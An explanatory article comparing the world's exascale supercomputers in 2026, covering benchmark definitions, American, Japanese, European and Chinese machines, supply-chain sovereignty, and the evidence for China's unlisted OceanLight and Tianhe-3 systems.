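# US exascale supercomputers in the international race: Fugaku, JUPITER and China's unlisted machines

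## What counts as an exascale computer, and which countries have one

An exascale computer is a supercomputer that performs at least 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) calculations a second, a thousand times the threshold for the previous generation, petascale. A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors on a fast network, all working on one problem. Governments buy the largest ones mainly to simulate things such as the climate, new materials, fusion plasmas and nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the public ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, listed five exascale machines. Three are American (Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan), one is in Germany (JUPITER) and one is in China (LineShine), which has ranked first since June 2026. Japan's Fugaku, which led the ranking before Frontier, runs at a little under half the exascale threshold. Outside specialists believe that China has also built exascale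 machines that it never entered in the ranking.

The "calculations" in the definition are floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A computer that does 10¹⁸ of them a second runs at one exaflop/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Many chips handle short numbers several times faster than long ones, so speed depends on the length of the numbers used. Scientific simulation normally uses double precision, in which each number takes up 64 bits, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. By convention, a machine counts as exascale only if it sustains at least one exaflop/s in double precision on a benchmark called High Performance Linpack (HPL).

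"Sustains" separates a measured speed from a theoretical one. Peak speed is a paper calculation, as TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain: count the operations that the hardware can finish in one tick of its clock, then multiply by the number of ticks a second. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (the separate calculating units inside its processors) running at 1.55 billion ticks a second. Its listed peak of 2.736 exaflop/s therefore implies 128 operations per core per tick. On HPL it sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of that. El Capitan, in second place, has the higher peak of the two, 2.821 exaflop/s, but sustained only 1.809, or 64 percent. A ranking by peak speed would still have the American machine ahead. (The percentages are rough, since TOP500 works out peaks from advertised clock rates, which chips do not always keep to.)

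### How a machine gets onto the TOP500

HPL measures how long a computer takes to solve a very large system of n linear equations in n unknowns, with random coefficients. The system is dense, which means practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program first factors the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, reordering the rows as it goes to keep rounding errors small. It then finds the unknowns one after another by substitution. Factoring accounts for nearly all the work, about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the time taken.

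Operators may choose n, and they choose a large value because processors spend too much of their time passing messages on a small problem. TOP500 suggests filling about 80 percent of the memory. If n is 20 million, the coefficients alone occupy 3.2 petabytes, and the solution takes about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations. That would take an hour and a half at exactly one exaflop/s, or 40 minutes at LineShine's listed speed.

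The TOP500 call for participation (TOP500, 2026) bans several methods that would inflate a machine's score. Entrants may not use shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer operations than the standard count assumes, so the machine would be credited with operations it never performed. They also may not solve the problem in lower precision and then refine the answer, or emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software with whole-number operations. These last two rules keep chips with very fast low-precision arithmetic from using that speed to raise their scores.

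TOP500 has published its list every June and November since 1993. A manufacturer or site submits a description of the machine by a deadline a few weeks before publication, and Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, collects the HPL results. The machine must be installed, useful for a range of scientific problems and available for an extended period, which rules out hardware assembled only to run the benchmark. For a random sample of entries, the list's organizers ask the supplier to put them in touch with the site to confirm the details. They reserve the right to verify the results themselves but do not routinely rerun the test.

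Submitting a system to the TOP500 is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) says that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois boycott the list, even where they run HPL for their own purposes. The list therefore shows only the minimum a country has. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list and the United States had 163. That gap reflects willingness to report as well as the number of machines.

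### The American programme and its three machines

The United States reached exascale with two sums of about $1.8 billion each, which are easy to confuse. One funded the Exascale Computing Project (ECP), which the Department of Energy ran from 2016 to 2024. The other was the maximum value of an offer to buy computers.

When ECP, a research and development project, closed, its director, Lori Diachin (2024), reported in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* that its final cost baseline was $1,812.3 million. A little over two-fifths of the money from the department's Office of Science went to scientific applications, and about a quarter each to general-purpose software and hardware research. The project rewrote 24 applications, developed some 70 software products and paid six American manufacturers to work on components. Its hardware research helped develop Slingshot, the network that now links the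 processors in all three American exascale systems and in three other systems in the world's top ten, two in Italy and one in Switzerland.

The project's managers judged the applications by a different standard from HPL. For eleven of them, the target was a fiftyfold improvement on each program's own measure of useful scientific work. Nine passed it, with gains between 70-fold and 3,467-fold. Faster hardware accounts for only part of these gains, and HPL scores don't reflect the work of rewriting the programs. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, ran more than 500 times faster on Frontier after six years of rewriting than its predecessor had in 2016.

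The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) did not buy the computers; the laboratories did, through their own contracts. System procurement is "not part of the SC-ECP", according to the Department of Energy's budget document *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* (2023), which uses "SC-ECP" for the Office of Science's part of the project. The project's own *Overview of the ECP* likewise lists the purchases of Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan as a separate component of a wider Exascale Computing Initiative. In its April 2018 announcement, *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018), the department invited manufacturers to bid for at least two systems, at $400 million to $600 million each. The one for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee became Frontier, and the one for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California became El Capitan.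 The department had authorised Aurora, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, the year before.

In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass one exaflop/s. It is used for open science. Researchers compete for time on it and have used it to study fusion materials, climate and reactor design.

Aurora does the same kind of work at Argonne, on hardware that the Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* (2024) also promoted for AI. In 2018 the department expected it in 2021. The 2023 budget document described it as deployed in 2022, but by Diachin's account the full installation took until June 2023. Aurora did not cross the exascale threshold until May 2024, when it reached 1.01 exaflop/s on 87 percent of the machine. The date from which a country "has" an exascale computer can therefore vary by two years, depending on whether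 it refers to delivery or to a measured result.

El Capitan followed in November 2024 and took first place from Frontier with an HPL score of 1.742 exaflop/s. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) still gave that figure the following June, and a later run raised it to 1.809. Diachin had expected the machine to exceed two exaflop/s, which it does at peak but has not done on HPL. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. After a short period of open research, it moved to classified work on stockpile stewardship, which keeps the weapons reliable without test explosions.

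### The listed machines in November 2026

Two more machines have joined since. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, at exactly 1.000 exaflop/s, and LineShine appeared in June 2026. The figures below come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). They also hold for November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) announced that the ten leading systems had not changed and that only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever. In the last column, a CPU is a general-purpose processor and a GPU is an accelerator, a chip that performs the same operation on many numbers at once.

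| Rank | Machine | Country | HPL, sustained (exaflop/s) | Peak (exaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 42.2 | Chinese LX2 CPUs only |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 29.7 | AMD CPUs and GPUs |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 24.6 | AMD CPUs and GPUs |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 38.7 | Intel CPUs and GPUs |
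| 5 | JUPITER | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 15.8 | Nvidia CPUs and GPUs |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 0.442 | 0.537 | 29.9 | Fujitsu A64FX CPUs only |

China has the fastest single machine, LineShine, but the United States has the most listed capacity. The three U.S. systems total 4.17 exaflop/s, nearly twice LineShine's speed. Aurora and JUPITER barely exceed the exascale threshold of 1 exaflop/s.

Electricity use was one of the main obstacles to exascale. The Department of Energy wanted its machines to need no more than 20 to 30 megawatts. Frontier and El Capitan meet that limit, but Aurora does not. JUPITER performs about 63 billion operations a second per watt, El Capitan 61 billion, LineShine 52 billion, Aurora 26 billion, and Fugaku, the oldest of the six machines in the table, 15 billion.

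All of this depends on HPL, which is an easy test in one respect. In a dense problem, the processor can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, so the arithmetic units stay busy. Many scientific programs don't allow such reuse. TOP500 itself cautions that Linpack "results should not be taken too seriously" and advises buyers to time the programs they mean to run.

A second benchmark, HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), more closely resembles those programs. It solves a sparse system, in which most of the coefficients are zero, by improving a guess step by step. The processor does little arithmetic on each number before it needs the next one, so memory and the network limit its speed. Machines therefore score far lower than on HPL. LineShine leads TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) table with 22.00 petaflop/s, one percent of its HPL speed, so every listed machine is more than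 45 times too slow to count as exascale by this measure. El Capitan is second with 17.41. Fugaku, ninth on HPL, is third with 16.00, ahead of Frontier (14.05) and almost three times as fast as Aurora (5.61). JUPITER has not submitted a result.

HPL-MxP shifts the ranking in the opposite direction. It poses the same kind of dense problem as HPL but lets the machine do most of the work in lower precision and then correct the answer, which HPL forbids. It roughly represents the arithmetic used in AI. In the June 2026 results from TOP500 (2026), El Capitan led with 16.7 exaflop/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.92. Lower precision made El Capitan 9.2 times as fast as it is on HPL and Aurora 11.5 times, but LineShine only 3.6 times. TOP500 attributed LineShine's smaller gain to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

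The Chinese machine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on HPL and a quarter faster on HPCG, but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP, because the two designs have different strengths. The gap between HPL and HPL-MxP results is wider still for CHIE-4, a system built from Nvidia's AI hardware and owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. It ranks 21st on HPL, at 0.135 exaflop/s, but reaches 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, so anyone who left out the precision could call it an exascale computer.

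## Fugaku and JUPITER: what it means to be first, and to be home-grown

Japan's Fugaku is the best-known machine to have passed one exaflop/s in low precision but not in double precision. The research institute RIKEN and the electronics company Fujitsu developed it, and RIKEN runs it in Kobe. It entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2020, with 415 petaflop/s on HPL. It improved to 442 petaflop/s that November and held first place for four lists in a row, through November 2021. On HPL-AI, the lower-precision benchmark now called HPL-MxP, it reached 1.42 exaflop/s in June 2020 and 2.0 in November. The June result was the first above one exaflop/s on any benchmark, in any precision.

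Some accounts therefore call Fugaku the first exascale computer, while others give that title to Frontier for its 2022 HPL result. Each claim is correct for the benchmark it uses. Each core in Fugaku works on 512 bits at a time, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones, so doing most of the work in 16 bits makes the same hardware about four times as fast. After the correction step, the HPL-AI score is calculated from the standard number of operations for a problem of that size. In 2020 Fugaku therefore produced accurate answers at an exascale rate, but it did not reach 10¹⁸ double-precision operations a second, a rate Frontier later achieved.

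The date of a first place can mislead too, since Fugaku topped two lists before it began full-scale operation in March 2021. Fujitsu finished delivering the hardware only in May 2020. The June run used 152,064 processors, about 96 percent of the machine (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). The November run used all 158,976. Researchers did use Fugaku in 2020, however, to study how well face masks work.

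A machine also keeps its TOP500 rank when it is switched off, because the rank rests on a past measurement. On 16 November 2026, the day TOP500 published its latest edition with Fugaku still ninth, RIKEN announced that an outsider had gained access to the machine's operating system. Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) reported that the institute had suspended operation with no date for a restart and was investigating whether any information had leaked.

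### What Fugaku's design bought

Fugaku's designers wanted about 100 times the performance of its predecessor, the K computer, which would have meant roughly one exaflop/s. They achieved a little over 40 times K's performance on HPL. They did better on programs that depend on memory, because of how they designed the processor.

That processor is Fujitsu's A64FX. It has 48 cores for calculation and up to four more that run the operating system, so that its tasks do not interrupt the calculations. Fugaku has one A64FX in each of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and no accelerators. The memory is in the same package as the processor, a few millimetres from the cores. Fujitsu also designed the network, called Tofu, short for "torus fusion". It links each node directly to its neighbours in a six-dimensional grid, and its controller is built into the processor chip.

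Memory this close to the processor is fast. An A64FX can perform about 3.4 trillion double-precision operations a second and fetch about a trillion bytes a second from memory. Each 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so the chip can do about 26 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number. LineShine's LX2 processor also has memory in the package, but its arithmetic is much faster relative to its memory. Dongarra gives it a peak of 60.3 trillion operations a second and a memory speed of about 4 trillion bytes a second, or about 120 operations for each number fetched. A program that does only a few operations on each number leaves both chips idle most of the time, especially the LX2.

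HPCG is a program of that kind, and its results follow the same pattern. In TOP500's June 2026 figures, Fugaku's HPCG speed is 3.6 percent of its HPL speed. The ratio is about 1 percent for El Capitan, Frontier and LineShine, and about half a percent for Aurora. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Fugaku lost first place on HPL to Frontier in 2022 but stayed first on HPCG until El Capitan overtook it in June 2025.

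Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has by far the worst HPL score per watt of the leading machines. Its HPCG score, however, works out to 0.54 petaflop/s per megawatt, about level with the 0.52 of LineShine, a 2026 machine, and below El Capitan's 0.59. This comparison is rough because the power figures come from HPL runs.

The design limits each processor to 32 gigabytes of fast memory, so programs with a lot of data have to spread it over many nodes. Each LX2 has the same amount of fast memory and another 256 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory. The whole programme cost about ¥130 billion, or a little over $1 billion. That is well above what the US Department of Energy offered for each of its machines in 2018, but the Japanese figure includes the development of a new processor, while the United States paid for much of its research separately.

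### JUPITER reaches exactly one exaflop/s

JUPITER has a narrower claim to be first. It was the first exascale machine in Europe and the first on the TOP500 outside the United States, though whether China had one earlier is disputed. It is on the campus of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. In June 2025 it entered the list in fourth place with 793 petaflop/s, a preliminary result from part of the machine while engineers were still installing the rest. By November it was complete, and TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) gave its new score as 1.000 exaflop/s, which kept it in fourth place.

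JUPITER's listed score is for its Booster section, which has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each combining a 72-core CPU and a GPU in one package. JUPITER has no HPCG submission, but Switzerland's Alps uses the same chips and reaches 0.84 percent of its HPL speed on that benchmark. At the same ratio, JUPITER would score about 8.4 petaflop/s, roughly half of Fugaku's score. This is only an estimate, because JUPITER and Alps have different networks. JUPITER does better in low precision, ranking fourth on HPL-MxP in November 2025, behind the three American exascale machines.

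JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. Half came from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), and Germany's federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. EuroHPC is a legal and funding body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. By November 2025 it had procured eleven, according to EuroHPC's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). It also pays for research intended to give Europe a complete supply chain of its own, from processors to applications.

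Scientists, companies and public bodies anywhere in Europe can apply for time on EuroHPC's machines. JUPITER's main uses are climate and weather simulation, research on materials and medicines, and training AI models.

### Home-grown, layer by layer

A supercomputer combines several layers that can each come from a different country, though governments often describe a machine as home-grown, or "sovereign". The lowest layer is the instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands and that programmers must prepare their software for. A company designs a chip that carries out those commands, and a factory makes it. Another company may supply the interconnect (the network between nodes), and another may assemble the machine.

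| Layer | El Capitan | Fugaku | JUPITER | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | x86 (US); AMD's own for GPUs | Arm (UK) | Arm (UK); Nvidia's own for GPUs | Arm (UK) |
| Chip design | AMD (US) | Fujitsu (Japan) | Nvidia (US) | Custom Chinese chip, designer undisclosed |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) | Undisclosed |
| Interconnect | HPE Slingshot (US) | Fujitsu Tofu (Japan) | Nvidia InfiniBand (US) | LingQi (China) |
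| Assembly | HPE (US) | Fujitsu (Japan) | Eviden (France) | Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and partners (China) |
| Funding | US Department of Energy | Japanese government | EuroHPC and Germany | State-run centre in Shenzhen |

El Capitan comes closest to being home-grown among the three machines whose suppliers are all publicly known, but its chips are made in Taiwan by the same manufacturer that makes Fugaku's. Fugaku also uses the Arm instruction set, which belongs to a British company that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2016. Fujitsu had used SPARC in the K computer but switched to Arm because far more software exists for it. Using a foreign instruction set is a mild form of dependence, because Arm licenses its instruction set to companies that then design their own cores, as Fujitsu did for the A64FX.

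This is why one can call LineShine's processor both Arm-based and Chinese. Ma (2026) calls the machine "homegrown" in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On the Chinese news site Guancha, 翁 (2026) writes in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that China controls every layer "from chip, network and storage to system software", and describes the LX2 as an Arm design. Neither claim establishes who makes the chip. Dongarra, whose report draws on technical details of the system, writes that the "exact processor model, fabrication process, and manufacturer are not stated". The United States and Japan both rely on Taiwan for fabrication, so this layer matters most to a claim of full independence. Nobody outside the project can check it for LineShine.

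JUPITER has the weakest claim of the four to home-grown chips. The French company Eviden assembled the machine and supplied its racks and water-cooling system, but Nvidia designed both the processors and the network. The plans also include a smaller section built around Rhea1, an Arm processor from the French company SiPearl, but that section contributes nothing to the listed score.

The European case for calling JUPITER sovereign depends on who controls it. European public bodies own the machine and decide who may use it, and it stands on European soil under European law. A university with confidential medical data, or a company with an unreleased design, does not have to accept an American cloud provider's terms. Building the machine also keeps skills and orders at a European manufacturer. EuroHPC and its French partner GENCI go further and apply such terms to the technology itself. When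 EuroHPC signed the contract for its second exascale machine, its executive director, Anders Jensen, spoke of "pioneering European technologies", and the head of GENCI praised the decision to "embrace sovereign technologies".

Critics can object that control over a computer is worth less if another government controls the supply of its parts. 翁 reports that American export controls stopped the Shenzhen centre that owns LineShine from using American GPUs, so it built the machine without any. Europe is an American ally and faces no such ban, but a ban would leave it in a worse position than the Shenzhen centre, because it has no processor of its own that could replace Nvidia's at this scale. JUPITER would keep running for as long as spare parts and software support lasted, but Europe could not build another machine like it. "Sovereign" therefore fairly describes how Europe uses JUPITER, but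 not how it obtained it.

Buying American processors also gave Europe an efficient machine without the years it would have taken to develop a competitive processor first. JUPITER does more double-precision arithmetic per watt on HPL than any other exascale machine. Japan took the slower route of developing its own processor for Fugaku, and has now decided not to repeat it.

### Japan's next machine and Europe's

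Fugaku's successor, provisionally named FugakuNEXT, should start operating around 2030. In August 2025 RIKEN (2025) announced that the machine would be the first Japanese flagship to use GPUs and that Nvidia would lead their design. Fujitsu is responsible for the overall system and the CPU, a new Arm chip called MONAKA-X. In a presentation at the launch, Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, stressed continuity with Fugaku's Arm architecture (Matsuoka, 2025, *RIKEN launches international initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for "FugakuNEXT" development*). The technology site Tom's Hardware put the development budget at more than ¥110 billion, about $740 million, and reported that Nvidia would also help design the link between CPU and GPU.

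The three partners published their basic design in RIKEN's *Release of the "FugakuNEXT" Basic Design Technical Report* (May 2026). The Japanese chip, Fujitsu's CPU, would do little of the arithmetic. At peak in double precision, the CPUs would supply 0.048 exaflop/s, less than 2 percent of the total, and the GPUs about 2.6. The designers had not yet chosen the network between the nodes.

These figures also suggest that Japan is not trying to regain first place on HPL. FugakuNEXT's planned double-precision peak is slightly below the one LineShine already has, four years before FugakuNEXT is due. But in 16-bit arithmetic, its GPUs would reach 150 exaflop/s. RIKEN expects much of the improvement over Fugaku to come from lower precision and from AI models that replace parts of a simulation.

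Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, should arrive much sooner. EuroHPC signed the contract with Eviden in November 2025, and installation was due to start in 2026 at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Buying, installing and maintaining the machine will cost €354.8 million. EuroHPC pays half, and France, the Netherlands and Greece pay the rest. The French atomic energy commission, CEA, will operate the machine. It gives a figure of €554 million, which covers five years of operation.

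Most of its computing power will again come from American chips, this time AMD's 256-core Venice CPUs and MI430X GPUs. CEA describes the GPUs as "engineered for sovereign AI", although an American company designs and sells them. Europe's own contribution will grow in two places. A separate section for programs that do not need GPUs will use Rhea2, SiPearl's next Arm processor, and the whole machine will use the BXI v3 network from Eviden's Bull line, where JUPITER uses Nvidia's. Europe is thus supplying one more part of the system itself, while Japan, which designed its own main processor for Fugaku, is turning to an American supplier for nearly all of the arithmetic.

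## China's unlisted machines and its return to the ranking

China's Tianhe-2 and then Sunway TaihuLight led the TOP500 without a break from 2013 to 2017. Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting machines. insideHPC dates the halt to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. Distinguishing China's decision to withhold its largest machines from its decision to submit nothing at all resolves most of the disagreement.

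China last led the ranking in 2017, but in June 2018 it submitted a new result for Tianhe-2A, a rebuilt Tianhe-2, which took fourth place. Its flagships went unlisted in 2019. According to the trade site HPCwire, as cited by Data Center Dynamics (2021), Chinese operators provisionally entered two machines that year with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, then withdrew them before publication. Either would have beaten the American machine Summit, which led with 148.6 petaflop/s.

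Smaller Chinese machines stayed on the list for years afterwards. The June 2022 list included 173, more than any other country had, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, told the newspaper that some Chinese universities were still submitting data. By November 2026 only 18 Chinese systems remained, which put China seventh. A machine drops off when faster ones push it below 500th place, so a country that adds almost nothing loses its old entries within a few years. China began withholding its flagships in 2019 but stopped submitting almost everything only later, probably around 2023, the year Reuters gives.

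The evidence about the withheld machines varies in quality. A TOP500 result is the best kind, because every entrant runs HPL under the same rules. In a research paper, named people describe the machine and how they measured its speed, but they usually time a program they chose instead of HPL. A named conference speaker risks their reputation by giving a figure, but is often repeating what someone else said. When the source is anonymous, readers cannot even judge how the person would know.

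### Sunway OceanLight

OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, near Shanghai. It is the best documented of the unlisted machines, largely because of *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The team used 107,520 of OceanLight's nodes, with almost 42 million cores, to simulate a random quantum circuit, a sequence of randomly chosen operations on 100 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). The simulation represents the circuit as a network of tables of numbers and multiplies the tables together until a single result remains. The team divided this network into about a billion independent pieces, so the nodes seldom had to wait for one another.

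The program sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers, and 4.4 exaflop/s with a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Exascale status is usually judged in double precision, so neither result makes OceanLight an exascale machine by that standard.

The double-precision claim has a weaker source. The Next Platform (2021) reported in October that OceanLight had run HPL that March and sustained 1.05 exaflop/s, against a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, while drawing 35 megawatts. It cited an anonymous source in the United States whom it described as well informed about China. David Kahaner, who founded the Asian Technology Information Program, gave the same figures at a supercomputing conference in November, but he may have heard them from the same people, so his account adds little support.

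Published specifications offer a way to check the claim. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, who simulated rocket-engine combustion on OceanLight, give it 102,400 nodes. Each has one processor with a double-precision peak of 13.824 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second). The peak of the whole machine is then

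102,400 × 13.824 teraflop/s ≈ 1.42 exaflop/s.

TaihuLight, which has an earlier processor of the same family, sustained 74.16 percent of its peak on HPL, according to Dongarra. At that efficiency OceanLight would reach

1.42 × 0.7416 ≈ 1.05 exaflop/s,

which is the anonymous figure.

The close match is partly luck. The informant gave a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, not 1.42, which implies an efficiency of 81 percent. The node count also varies between papers, and with the 107,520 nodes that Liu and colleagues used, the result is 1.10 exaflop/s. A bigger weakness is that the calculation uses a different machine's efficiency. OceanLight needed an efficiency of about 71 percent to pass one exaflop/s, and Aurora reaches only 51 percent. At Aurora's efficiency, OceanLight would have reached 0.72 exaflop/s. The calculation shows that the hardware was large enough for the claim to be true, but not that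 anyone completed such a run in March 2021.

Another published result makes the claim more believable. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports that HPCG, the memory-limited benchmark, reached 5.91 petaflop/s on 42 million of OceanLight's cores, slightly more than Aurora's listed score. The run also shows that nearly the whole machine could work together on one demanding problem by November 2021. The score is 0.56 percent of the claimed HPL speed, about the same ratio as Aurora's. A low ratio would be expected from the design, since each processor can do about 360 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, compared with 120 for LineShine's and 26 for Fugaku's.

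Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* (2021) questioned how a machine that sustained 1.05 exaflop/s in double precision could manage only 1.2 exaflop/s in single. Many processors, including LineShine's LX2, are twice as fast in single precision as in double.

OceanLight's processor runs at about the same speed in single and double precision. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) gives its single-precision speed as 14 teraflop/s, almost exactly the double-precision figure. Liu and colleagues likewise compare their 1.2 exaflop/s with a single-precision peak of 1.5 exaflop/s, or 14 teraflop/s per node. They therefore reached 80 percent of peak, which is compatible with 74 percent on HPL because the peak is nearly the same in both precisions. The processor is faster only at 16 bits, where its peak is four times as high.

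### Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi

The evidence that Tianhe-3 was a second early exascale machine is much weaker. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, designed it and the earlier Tianhe machines. Three sets of figures are in circulation, but none comes from a published measurement of the full system.

| Account | Peak (exaflop/s) | HPL, sustained (exaflop/s) | Basis |
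|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Platform, October 2021 | 1.3 | Over 1, no exact figure | Anonymous source |
| Kahaner, November 2021 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Named speaker, passing on what he had been told |
| The Next Platform, after December 2023 | 2.05 | 1.57 | Rumour |

Data Center Dynamics explains the first increase by saying that the earlier figures described an incomplete system, which engineers finished only at the end of October 2021. But Kahaner said his numbers came from "the first Linpack run", which he had heard about two days before. If that was the first run, The Next Platform's source was wrong about a run in March. The later rise to 2.05 remains unexplained.

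The early descriptions of the hardware also differ from the later ones. In 2021, The Next Platform and Kahaner described Arm processors from the Chinese company Phytium, paired with separate accelerators. In 2022, NUDT's engineers published a different design, the MT-3000, which combines 16 general-purpose cores and 1,536 accelerator cores in one chip. They reported a double-precision speed of 11.6 teraflop/s for the chip and tested it in a 1,024-node prototype, which reached about 80 percent of its peak on HPL. The test is good evidence that the chip works, but the prototype was less than a hundredth the size of an exascale machine.

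The Next Platform calculated that Tianhe-3 would need 160,000 of these chips to reach its rumoured speed. The calculation assumes that speed, so it cannot corroborate the rumour. The site also assumed that each chip reached 11.6 teraflop/s on HPL and had a peak of 12.87. But 11.6 appears to be the peak, because the prototype's 1,024 chips would total 11.88 petaflop/s at that speed, and NUDT's engineers gave the prototype's peak as "nearly 12 petaflops". If so, the rumoured machine would need about 177,000 chips.

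Sources even disagree about which machine this is. In December 2023, Tianhe Xingyi made its public debut at the national supercomputer centre in Guangzhou, in southern China. The Next Platform took Xingyi to be another name for Tianhe-3, but several of its readers objected that Tianhe-3 is in the north of the country and that Xingyi is a separate, smaller machine. Press reports at the time described Xingyi as about twice as fast as Tianhe-2A, or around 200 petaflop/s at peak. The Next Platform attributed this figure to a translation error, mainly because a machine of that size would not be worth announcing, which is weak grounds for multiplying the published figure by ten. The readers' account is not settled either, because Kahaner had also placed Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou.

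### Who reached exascale first

Frontier's result of May 2022 is the first double-precision exascale result that anyone has submitted and published. China almost certainly had a machine with a peak above one exaflop/s before then, since the papers show OceanLight running on more than 100,000 nodes by November 2021. China probably also passed one exaflop/s on HPL first, because the hardware was big enough, the HPCG result is consistent with such a run, and the main technical objection fails. But the only testimony that the run took place is second-hand, so it can't count as a record. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in June 2022 that the list had received no runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3, "so, their performance remains a mystery". Tianhe-3 adds little to China's claim, because accounts of it differ on its figures, its hardware and possibly its location.

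### Why China kept quiet

The usual explanation is American sanctions. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In February 2015 it added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In June 2019 it added the manufacturer Sugon and several chip designers, and in April 2021 seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including Phytium and the centres in Wuxi, which runs OceanLight, and Shenzhen, which now has LineShine.

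In June 2022, the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quoted an unnamed Chinese scientist as saying that institutions had "halted indefinitely" their reports to the TOP500 because of "trade frictions". Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese researchers have told Dongarra for years that they did not have permission to submit, and that the aim was to avoid attention from Washington.

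The dates only partly fit. China still took first place with TaihuLight the year after the 2015 listings. The two machines were withdrawn in the same year as the second round, but the third round came after the reported exascale runs of March 2021. The Next Platform reports that a contact at a Chinese facility was already complaining in April that the engineers would get no international recognition, so the decision to keep quiet probably came before those listings, which may have reinforced it.

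The secrecy was also oddly incomplete. China withheld OceanLight's Linpack score, the headline number that determines a machine's place in the TOP500, but Chinese researchers published its node count, processor design and HPCG score, all of which American officials could read. The researchers also won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's best-known research award, for the quantum simulation.

This has encouraged other theories about why China kept its exascale machines off the TOP500. The Next Platform suggested that China expected Frontier within months and did not want a brief stay at the top, or that it hoped to make the ranking worthless by staying away. Neither theory explains why China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also leaves out the exascale machines. According to insideHPC, the leading entry on that list is an unnamed system with a peak of 620 petaflop/s. If China had merely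 disliked the TOP500, it could still have publicized the machines at home. A desire to avoid publicity that might bring more sanctions would explain both omissions.

### LineShine breaks the silence

The Shenzhen centre originally planned a different exascale machine. Sugon was to build the two-exaflop/s system by 2022, using processors from Hygon, which made a version of AMD's x86 design under licence. The 2019 listings cut off that source. Sugon proposed a newer Hygon processor and a Hygon accelerator instead, but Kahaner doubted in 2021 that it could switch soon, and the planned machine never appeared on the TOP500.

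Dongarra reports that LineShine's hardware development began in 2023. Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University led the design, according to the university's announcement, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). LineShine gave the centre the exascale computer it had lacked, on a design that needs no licence from AMD, though no published account calls it a replacement for the Sugon machine.

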